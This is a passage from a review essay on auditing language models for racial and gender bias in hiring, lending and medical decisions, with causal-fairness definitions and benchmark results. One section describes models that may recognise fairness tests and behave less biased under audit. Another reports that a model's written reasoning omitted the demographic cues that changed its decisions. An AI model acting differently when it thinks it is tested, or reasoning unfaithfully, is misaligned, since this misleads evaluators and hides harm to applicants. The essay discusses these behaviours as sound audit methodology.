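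The models they tested identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, while gender became clear only as the researchers added activities, volunteering and hobbies. But hiding the languages might not hide ethnicity. The researchers always removed languages last when testing Gemini, so it never received a résumé that listed a mosque or temple but no languages.

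Eighteen models then compared each altered résumé with the original and, in a separate test, scored every résumé on its own. Résumés with Chinese male markers ranked highest on average, and those with Malay and Indian female markers ranked near the bottom. The best-treated group's win rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the worst-treated group's. Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of eight groups, but the models also agreed moderately to strongly on how the groups ranked.

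These details can be relevant to the job. Membership in a robotics club, for example, may indicate technical skills. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups ranked similarly across different kinds of occupation, and that when only the stated language differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested. None of the advertisements required a particular language. But about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could reasonably be expected to help with customers or colleagues. The test can't separate the effect of language as a skill from its effect as a sign of ethnicity.

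The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so the gaps show how models react to strong cues, not how often real applicants lose out. Ordinary prose can also reveal a person's demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine open models could identify demographic groups from résumés that contained no identifying details.

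### Can an audit switch race?

A name swap treats the languages, schools and clubs on a résumé as separate from race. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether they are.

On one view, race is a variable that an experiment can change while everything else stays the same. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, takes this view of discrimination. According to Phenomenal World (2019), he cites an American court that asked whether an employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race". In a causal diagram, race affects hiring both directly and through the applicant's qualifications. An audit holds qualifications fixed to measure the direct effect.

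A counterfactual probe based on a causal model requires that model to be modular, which means that one part of it can change without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that race and sex meet this condition. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social category, so the relation is constitutive rather than causal. Similarly, being top of a football league consists in having the most points, so nobody can change one and leave the other alone.

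Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, applies the argument to audits. Suppose a Black and a white applicant both list a high-school diploma. Segregation has left many American cities with schools of unequal quality, so an employer may interpret the same diploma differently for the two applicants. If both résumés named a mostly white school, the employer would make new assumptions about the Black applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, make the same point about a Black person and a white person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood. A prosecutor may find the location surprising only for the white person.

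Evaluators can test part of this argument. If a diploma counts for less under one name than another, a factorial design will show an interaction. Bertrand and Mullainathan found something similar in human employers: better credentials raised callbacks much less for résumés with African-American names. Hoffmann and colleagues found only tiny interactions in Gemini's ratings of freelancers. But experiments can't settle Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to the word "interaction" itself, which is that it implies an arrest record has a meaning of its own before anyone knows whose it is.

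Kohler-Hausmann considers audits valuable evidence of discrimination but denies that they work by isolating race. An experiment could show just as clearly that an employer rejects people with freckles, but rejecting Black applicants is a different kind of wrong because of the history and social position that being Black involves. Calling the result discrimination also requires a judgement that two applicants with the credentials used in the audit deserve the same treatment, and researchers make that judgement when they decide what to hold constant.

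Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that an audit changes a signal of race rather than race itself, and that this can reveal discrimination even if race is a social construction. The argument works if the names differ only in what they convey about race. The status and familiarity ratings cast doubt on that condition for many names.

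### Which changes count as a change of race

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that other features make up race but argue that race can still be a cause. They describe the same situation at two levels of detail, using the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A detailed model lists shades such as crimson, scarlet and turquoise, while a simpler one lists only red and blue. A rule called an alignment assigns each shade to a colour. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if every switch from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the pecking. In that case, the bird pecked because the object was red, even though nobody can change an object's colour without changing its shade.

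In an audit, race belongs to the simpler model, and appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and similar features belong to the detailed one. The audit then relies on this equation:

P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

Here do(...) stands for an intervention, and the two résumés differ only in the name. The equation holds if all the specific changes that count as changing race have the same effect. But an employer may react differently to replacing Greg with Jamal than to replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, even though both change the applicant's likely race. If so, there is no single effect of race until someone decides how to weight the changes.

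The previous section set a similar condition for a single effect of gender, but across wordings rather than cues. Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested don't meet the condition across cues for race. If one cue for Black users raises the recommended salary and another lowers it, an average of the two describes neither response. Some of the disagreement may come from other things the cues change, such as prompt length, but an evaluator who uses a single cue has the same problem and can't detect it.

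Even if all the cues agreed, the evaluator would still have to decide which people to compare. A résumé that is typical of white applicants may describe very few Black applicants. Mossé and colleagues point out that the comparison can still be worth making, for instance if an auditor believes Black students from mostly white schools deserve the same opportunities as their white classmates. But an agent that treats those two groups alike may still treat Black applicants from other schools unfairly.

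The US Supreme Court faced a choice of this kind in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), where an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. An evaluator faces the same choice when a woman's covering letter mentions "my husband". Making the applicant a man and keeping the husband compares a straight woman with a gay man, while also changing the husband to a wife compares her with a straight man. Both edits change the applicant's gender, so the evaluator should report which one the probe used.

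### Is a response to the cue enough?

An auditor might reply that an agent that accepts Emily and rejects Lakisha has harmed someone, whatever race is, so none of this needs settling. The critics accept part of this argument. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite legal scholars who argue that people can suffer racial discrimination whatever their actual race, because the wrong is acting on the social meanings of race. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, an employment practice is unlawful if race was "a motivating factor", even if other factors played a part, so an employer could not defend itself just by showing that the agent also reacted to class.

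The reply is strongest when the claim is about harm. If an agent consistently penalises a name, people with that name lose opportunities, and an evaluator can show this without a theory of race. A legal claim needs more, because the statute prohibits decisions motivated by race and does not mention names or grammar. Qwen's lower scores for every surname would not show that race motivated its decisions. OLMo2's reaction to dialect is a harder case because it affects people who write in a dialect associated with Black Americans, but the model showed no sign of having inferred anyone's race. A complaint about the burden on those writers would be easier to support than one about the agent's reasons.

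An agent's response to a cue can be justified, as when an employer needs someone who speaks Tamil. Finding no response to one cue doesn't show that the agent is fair, because an agent that ignores names may still react to dialect, languages or schools. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend testing several cues that people really use and reporting the result for each.

The harm to a group also depends on how many of its members show the cue. Suppose an agent's approval rate is 8 percentage points lower for applications in a certain dialect, and one in ten applicants from the group writes in it. The group's overall approval rate then falls by 0.8 points. A 2-point penalty on certain names would lower the overall rate more, by 1 point, if half the group had such names.

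## How the question's format and the model's recognition of a test change the result

Two audits can test the same model with the same kind of cue and reach opposite conclusions. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B both preferred women's names when choosing from a set of job candidates, but gave women lower salaries than equally qualified men when setting a salary for one candidate at a time. The task and the number of candidates in the prompt changed together, so the study can't show which change reversed the result.

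### Early results in both directions

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 for a yes or no on 70 decisions, from approving a mortgage to granting parole. Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and less likely for people over 60. The racial effect was smaller when a name replaced the stated race, and its direction stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the questions in other styles, such as a bulleted list or an emotional appeal. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal removed most of the difference. A later reanalysis of two other models on the same scenarios, known as DiscrimEval, found no demographic effect larger than that of rewording the questions.

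In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, covering four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and titles in the résumé and interview transcript. Eight models summarised each candidate and gave a score from 1 to 5. The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5 still did so when the researchers changed the job's location to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

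GPT-3.5 had also scored the original applications, and which racial group passed more often depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often if a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and they compare different people, so the gaps may reflect real differences in qualifications.

Other audits from the same period found penalties for women and minority applicants. Lukk lists four, all of which showed the model one candidate at a time, as Tamkin and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues did. So whether the model judges candidates alone or compares them can't explain the whole disagreement.

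### A change between model generations

The models themselves may have changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 the same task. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model read one profile at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview.

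GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. An earlier field experiment at 108 large American companies had found a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results lose significance after correction for the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

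The net gaps are much smaller than the flip rates. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers to the two names in 15 percent of pairs. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model responds. They think developers first overcorrected a bias that models had learned from ordinary text, then came closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with a gap of 2.12 points toward White names in 2023, 0.61 points toward Black names in 2024 and no gap in 2026. But the study did not compare models before and after post-training, and the evidence for a bias toward White names comes from a single model.

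Model generation may well matter, but the earlier audits suggest that the amount of information and the form of the answer matter too. Claude 2.0, which dates from 2023, favoured people who were not White. GPT-3.5 itself, though perhaps in a different version, gave minority applicants higher scores in Gaebler and colleagues' study. There it read a full application and wrote a summary before scoring, whereas Gao and colleagues gave it a short profile and allowed a one-word answer.

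### When the prompt describes a real employer

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how much the surrounding text matters. They gave models real résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With little other context, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

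When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any condition was 12 points, and every bias that appeared favoured Black candidates and women.

The gap in the Meta condition disappeared when the three commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected almost everyone. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

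Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but removing it left them about as large. The selective instruction may have an effect because a small preference can change a yes-or-no answer only for applicants near the cut-off, and a stricter standard may put different applicants, or more of them, close to it. If so, the same preference could produce no gap at a lenient employer and a large one at a selective employer. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent will treat applicants should therefore use the employer's own prompt, including its acceptance standard.

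### Rating people and ranking them

Lukk kept the models and the appeals the same and changed the question. Fourteen models considered 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, with names that signalled four racial groups and two genders. Depending on the question, the models rated each appeal from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority or divided $10,000 among them.

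In the rating task, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the ranking task, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions behind, though that gap could be due to chance, and Black claimants were level with White claimants. All these effects are small, and the direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants.

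*The Audit Decides the Verdict* tests whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and triage. The researchers took 12 profiles for each field from AgentFairBench and gave every profile 40 names. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with open weights (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5) and three commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. Before collecting data, the researchers settled on their main test, whether Black job applicants do better in ratings than in rankings.

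The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The researchers had also planned 36 comparisons across three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants), and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no format, the shortlisting rates for Black and White job applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. Having the models submit their answers through a software tool, as an agent would, also made no detectable difference.

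Listing a candidate first raised their rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Position effects also vary between models. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four other models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified. All four chose the better-qualified candidate more often when that résumé came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose that candidate less than half the time when the résumé came first. An audit that always listed the White applicant first could find a racial bias in either direction, depending on the model.

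Roy and colleagues also found that the answer format affects which changes an evaluator can detect. They removed required qualifications from résumés and compared several formats. Scores from 0 to 100 revealed the change most reliably, and yes-or-no answers least reliably. In one example, MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after three required qualifications were removed, but the model shortlisted every version every time. A yes-or-no question that doesn't detect the loss of required qualifications can easily miss the effect of a name too.

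### What the null results rule out

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* used equivalence tests to find out whether its null results only reflected a lack of data. These tests check whether the data rule out an effect of a chosen size. The sizes were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, both taken from Lukk's results. The table gives the results for Black applicants compared with White ones.

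| | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a rating advantage of 0.090 points ruled out? | Yes: at most 0.084 | Yes: the 95% interval is 0.016 to 0.074 | Yes: the 95% interval is −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Is a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions ruled out? | Yes: at most 0.052 | No: the test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.132 or more | No: the test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.232 or more |

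The researchers reported formal equivalence tests only for hiring. For ratings in lending and triage, the conclusion follows from the narrow intervals.

The results rule out an effect of 0.090 points, but a smaller advantage for Black applicants is quite likely. Their ratings were about 0.05 points higher in hiring and lending, roughly half of Lukk's figure. The lending estimate is three standard errors from zero and would have been significant as a single planned test. In an exploratory rerun of the hiring ratings with two models, letting them reason before answering reduced the advantage from 0.075 points to 0.009.

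The ranking result for hiring depends on 3,000 extra requests, which the researchers disclose they made after seeing an inconclusive first estimate. The result rules out a ranking penalty as large as the clear one in Lukk's study, but only for Black applicants. Lukk found that penalty for Asian claimants.

The researchers also tested their analysis by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and estimating them. They estimated 0.48 for a planted disparity of 0.50, and 0.19 for one of 0.25. Their estimates for planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were close to the true values, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This confirms that the analysis would detect a large disparity in the rankings, but it does not test whether the models noticed the names.

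It is unclear why the reversal did not appear. When the researchers ran Lukk's appeals on their five models, both effects were in the original direction, but both intervals included zero. The charity appeals may differ from job and loan applications in some way that matters. The permission to tie may also explain the result, since a model that must put someone first has to break ties somehow. The prompts were also minimal, with no employer description or selective standard, so the study does not contradict Karvonen and Marks.

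The other large null result comes from medicine. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* covers 24 configurations of 17 models, including members of the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models assessed 6 new cases and, in most configurations, 50 cases from Q-Pain. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex, which the researchers either stated or signalled with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment.

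None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction across the whole study. For pain ratings this is strong evidence against a large bias, because the Q-Pain data rule out any difference much above a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because in 9 of 238 Q-Pain comparisons the researchers could not rule out a 10-point difference in how often the model offered one. With a less strict correction, applied within each model, six differences were significant. All six favoured Black patients and appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race rather than giving only a name. The researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance and describe the study as exploratory.

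In this audit's pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61 to 100 percent of responses. The pilot found no bias in the ratings, but the copying could have hidden it because the models hardly assessed pain themselves. In the main test, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. The difference averaged 0.13 points when the White man was called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, the researchers might have mistaken a reaction to one name for a bias.

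The choice of model affected the results far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses and another in 93 percent. Two copies of Gemma 3, run at different numerical precisions and on different software, differed by about 25 percentage points. An audit of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both have the same model name.

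### When a model recognises the test

A prompt containing four applications that are identical except for names from different racial groups looks like a test of bias. A model may have learned in training that the acceptable answer is to treat everyone alike, and may behave differently when the comparison is less obvious.

An audit can understate a gap if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent approves one group 5 percentage points less often, but shows no gap when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90 percent of an audit's prompts as tests, the audit will find a gap of 0.5 points. If it mistakes 2 percent of real applications for tests, the gap in use will be 4.9 points. More runs would make the audit's estimate more precise but no closer to 4.9. If the agent recognised every test prompt, the audit would provide no information about its ordinary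 behaviour.

Lukk found a pattern that fits this concern. When the appeals in a prompt were identical except for names associated with different races, the typical model split the $10,000 equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, it did so only 2 percent of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Part of this increase may be noise. Lukk measured the size of each gap regardless of its direction, so chance differences add to the average instead of cancelling out, while equal splits remove all differences, including those due to chance.

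Equal splitting may be a sign that the models recognised a test. Lukk notes that they rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical people gave different reasons for needing it, which suggests a response specific to race and gender. But a model might consider those reasons relevant. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* includes a better control, with applications that differ only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these, as they did all the applications that differed only in racial cues. They may have been hiding a preference in the racial case, but equal treatment is also the right answer when applications are otherwise identical.

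The researchers also asked the models directly. In a new conversation, they showed each model a request it had received and asked for its most likely purpose:

| What the model had ranked | "Fairness test" chosen from a list | Described as a fairness test in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
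| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always recognised the transparent tests. They also gave the same answer for the hobby comparisons, so these data can't separate the effect of recognising a test from that of seeing identical content. The multiple-choice figures for the disguised tests are unreliable, because the models chose "fairness test" just as often when there was no racial contrast. Offering the option seems to have suggested the answer. Even the open question measures only what a model says afterwards, which may differ from what influenced its decision.

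The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from a separate experiment by Bufan Gao and Elisa Kreiss, cited by Lukk, in which prompts that resembled an evaluation drew less biased answers about gender. This is a good reason to distrust a finding of no bias from a side-by-side test whose purpose is obvious. The concern is weaker for audits that show one person at a time, such as those of Gao and colleagues and the pain researchers. When the models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* described single-application requests in their own words, they never called them fairness tests.

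### How a disguised test works

A disguised test puts different applications in the same prompt, so that the names are no longer the only difference. The evaluator balances them across many prompts. With four applications, A to D, and names from four groups, four prompts are enough for one complete set:

| | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A, White | B, Black | C, Hispanic | D, Asian |
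| Prompt 2 | B, Hispanic | A, Asian | D, White | C, Black |
| Prompt 3 | C, Asian | D, Hispanic | A, Black | B, White |
| Prompt 4 | D, Black | C, White | B, Asian | A, Hispanic |

Each group appears once with each application and once in each position, an arrangement called a Graeco-Latin square. Every group therefore benefits once from the strongest application and once from any advantage of being listed first. If the effects of application, position and name simply add together, any remaining difference between the groups' average ranks is due to the names or to chance. If a model penalises a name only on weak applications, the average will not show that the penalty is limited to them.

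Disguising the test makes it less precise. Differences between the applications mostly determine each ranking, so the effect of a name can be detected only over many prompts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the first 150 disguised hiring prompts, sent to all five models, gave an interval for this effect of −0.15 to 0.20 positions. Another 600 prompts per model narrowed it to −0.04 to 0.06. The evaluator also can't point to a single file whose decision changes with the name, which is the simplest kind of evidence, because the competing applications change as well.

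Balancing applications across racial groups is also easy to get wrong. When the same researchers reran part of their rating test with reworded instructions, a flaw in the schedule paired Black names with weaker applications, and Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants under one wording. Correspondence audits are designed to prevent this mistake, and the researchers caught it only by checking which applications each group had received. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap was −0.01.

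A disguised test also needs a placebo, in which the evaluator takes names from a single group and divides them into made-up groups. Any gap between the made-up groups must be due to chance, so it provides a baseline for the real comparison. Lukk's $121 would be easier to interpret with such a baseline.

### Edits to prestige and framing

A name test measures only one kind of influence, even if the model doesn't recognize it as a test. Basu and Chakraborty used their method, ICE-Guard, to test demographic edits such as name swaps, framing edits that reword the same facts, and prestige edits. A prestige edit changes the source of a claim or credential, for example from JP Morgan's top-rated analyst to a retail investor's blog. Across the 11 models, prestige edits changed 5.8 percent of decisions, framing edits 5.0 percent and demographic edits 2.2 percent.

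The two larger averages, for prestige and framing edits, are close to the study's 5 percent baseline for harmless rewording. Most of the excess comes from investment decisions, where prestige edits changed 22.6 percent of answers. Without that field, the averages fall to 3.9 percent for prestige and 3.3 percent for framing. Hiring is the other clear case, where prestige edits changed 10.9 percent of answers and demographic edits changed 2.7 percent. In lending and healthcare, neither prestige nor framing edits changed more than 4 percent of decisions.

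More realistic cases may produce more flips. Basu and Chakraborty also built criminal justice cases from real American court records and gave them to GPT-5.2. Demographic edits changed 7.5 percent of its decisions, prestige edits 14 percent and framing edits 16 percent. On the invented criminal justice cases, the corresponding rates for all 11 models combined were 3.7, 2.8 and 1.8 percent. Both the cases and the models differ in this comparison, so realism may not be the only cause.

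Lukk's results support the same conclusion. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those who had brought it on themselves through an ordinary choice, such as quitting a job. People who blamed a stigmatised cause such as drinking received $795 more if they also said they were getting treatment. Both differences are several times the largest racial gap, and they appeared consistently across models and question formats. An evaluator who changed only the names would have missed both effects and learned almost nothing about what determined the payments.

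Unlike a name, a credential or the cause of someone's hardship may be a legitimate reason for a different decision. A leading analyst's recommendation may predict returns better than an anonymous blog, and a degree from a selective university may indicate something about a candidate's ability. A flipped decision shows that the model used the information. To judge whether the model gave it too much weight, the evaluator needs to know how well the information predicts the outcome.

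## Tests built on a known causal model

For real applicants, nobody knows exactly how much a degree or an address should count, or how a person's race or sex has affected the rest of the file. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial applicants from equations they write themselves. They then know what every field predicts and what would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group. They can turn the applicants into text, give the text to an agent and compare its decisions with what the equations imply.

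### One applicant, two counterfactuals

Suppose an agent scores job applicants from two groups. Let A be 0 for members of one group and 1 for members of the other, and suppose that

experience = 6 − 2A + U

score = 10 × experience + 3A

where experience is in years and U stands for everything else that affects it. The equation for experience describes the world, in which members of group 1 have two years less, perhaps because employers were slower to hire them. The equation for the score describes the agent, which gives 10 points for each year and 3 extra points for a name from group 1.

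An applicant from group 0 has seven years of experience and scores 70. To find out how this person would have scored as a member of group 1, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Infer the background factors. Since 7 = 6 − 0 + U, this person's U is 1.
2. Set the attribute, so that A becomes 1.
3. Propagate the change. Experience becomes 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 years.
4. Write the new text, a CV with a name from group 1 and five years of experience.

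The new CV scores 50 + 3 = 53, which is 17 points lower than the original. A counterfactual probe that changed only the name would keep the seven years, and the score would rise by 3 points to 73.

Both results are correct. The 3 points are the direct effect of the name, and members of group 0 can object to them because two identical CVs get different scores. The 17-point loss is the total effect of group membership, and members of group 1 can object to the procedure as a whole because of it. An auditor who calculated only the total effect would miss the unequal treatment of identical CVs.

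Fixing one problem can also make the other worse. If the developer removes the 3-point bonus, a name swap will show no effect, but the total loss for group 1 will grow to 20 points. The agent would have to give group 1 a 20-point bonus to bring the total effect to zero, and a name swap would then show a large difference.

### Which effects count as unfair

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, based a definition of fairness on the total effect. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols, for every decision y and every other group a′,

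P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the decision, x is the person's actual record, and a is their actual group. The researcher infers the background factors U from x and a. The left side keeps the person in their own group, and the right side moves them to the other group and includes the effects of that change.

A decision meets this definition if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect. In the invented example, the only such variable is U, and an agent can't work out U from a CV without using the applicant's group, because U = experience − 6 + 2A. The agent with the 20-point bonus is counterfactually fair because its score, 10 × (experience + 2A), depends only on U.

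Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge that group. In the paper's linear model, using both colour and race avoids this, because the insurer can subtract the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to driving.

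They also tested the approach on the records of 21,790 American law students. They subtracted the part of each student's earlier grades and entrance test score that race and sex predicted, and used what was left to predict first-year grades. The typical prediction error was about 5 percent larger than when they used all the original information.

Under counterfactual fairness, any effect of the protected attribute on a decision is unfair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that some effects are acceptable. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because more of them applied to departments with low admission rates. They do not consider it unfair for gender to affect admission through the choice of department. Under their definition, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the attribute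 been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that this definition becomes counterfactual fairness when every path is considered unfair.

To separate the paths, let Y₁(M₀) be the score of a person whose name comes from group 1 but who has the experience they would have had in group 0. Then

direct effect = average of Y₁(M₀) − average of Y₀ = +3

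indirect effect = average of Y₁ − average of Y₁(M₀) = −20

and the two add up to −17. The indirect effect can be divided further. Suppose that one of the two missing years comes from discrimination by earlier employers, and the other from a choice to study longer, which the auditor considers acceptable. The unfair effect is then 3 − 10 = −7. Chiappa and Gillam would correct the decision by removing only this part. An applicant from group 1 with five years of experience would get back one year and lose the name bonus, so their score would rise from 53 to 60.

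The equations can't determine which paths are fair. Someone who believes discrimination also influenced the decision to study longer would count both years, and the unfair effect would again be −17.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) looked for these patterns in real language models. They used US population statistics to generate 60,884 résumés in which education, experience, names and addresses varied with race, gender and age as they do in the population. They treated education and experience as legitimate paths, and names and addresses as illegitimate ones. In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and cancelled out enough that the total effect was too small to detect.

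Yu and colleagues also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé did not state or show the applicant's race or gender. This is puzzling because race and gender could affect those résumés only through the name, address, education and experience, which the analysis had already assigned to the indirect paths. A likely explanation is that the analysis put similar values of some variables into broad groups, so it could not account for a model's reaction to a particular name. If so, the models still reacted to something linked to race or gender in those 49 cases, but it is misleading to call the effect "direct".

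### Writing the counterfactual as a CV

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a benchmark that carries these steps through to realistic text. It has three causal diagrams, or graphs:

- **CV screening.** Race, gender and age affect education. Education then affects experience, social status, volunteering and professional certificates, and a candidate's quality depends on all of these except social status.
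- **Disease detection.** Migraine, sinusitis or influenza causes symptoms, which a patient describes in a post on a medical forum.
- **Workplace violence.** A nurse's gender, age and race affect their licence, department and seniority. All of these influence the risk of violence, which a model has to judge from an interview with the personnel department.

In the CV graph, the equation for education is

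education = 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + background

rounded to a whole number between 0 for high school and 3 for a doctorate. Race is 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White and 3 for Asian candidates. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and the age group runs from 0 to 2. A Black woman in the middle age group with a background term of 0.4 gets 0.8, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she had been White, she would have got 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The researchers do not have to infer the background term, because they recorded it when they generated her.

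GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the full list of attributes, a template taken from a real statement, and a persona with a motivation, a skill and a family anecdote. The original and the counterfactual use the same template and persona. The researchers turned off the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words, since a new random draw could have produced a completely different story.

For a model f, the individual causal concept effect is

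f(counterfactual text) − f(original text)

calculated for the probability of each possible answer. Across the three datasets, Toker and colleagues produced 3,247 pairs of texts for measuring it.

Human readers generally found the pairs convincing. They rated how likely it was that the same person had written both texts in parallel worlds, and the average was 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. The CVs scored lowest, at 4.07, and readers could find only 85 percent of the intended attributes in them.

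GPT-4o can also add achievements of its own when it writes the new version. In one published example, the researchers changed a marketing specialist's social background from low to medium, which changed no other attribute on the list. In the original she has "persevered and thrived" despite her background, while in the new version she has led teams and increased client engagement. These added achievements are part of the effect as the benchmark defines it, because GPT-4o is the last equation in the causal model, but a reader would not want to attribute a higher score to social background alone.

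### How sensitive the models were

Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly models react when an attribute changes and the variables it affects change with it. They added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers, which gives a number between 0 and 2, and compared this sum with how much the same change altered the candidate's quality in the equations. The table shows the results for CV screening.

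| Attribute changed | Effect in the equations | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Gender | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Age | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Education | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Work experience | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Certificates | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Volunteering | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Social status | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

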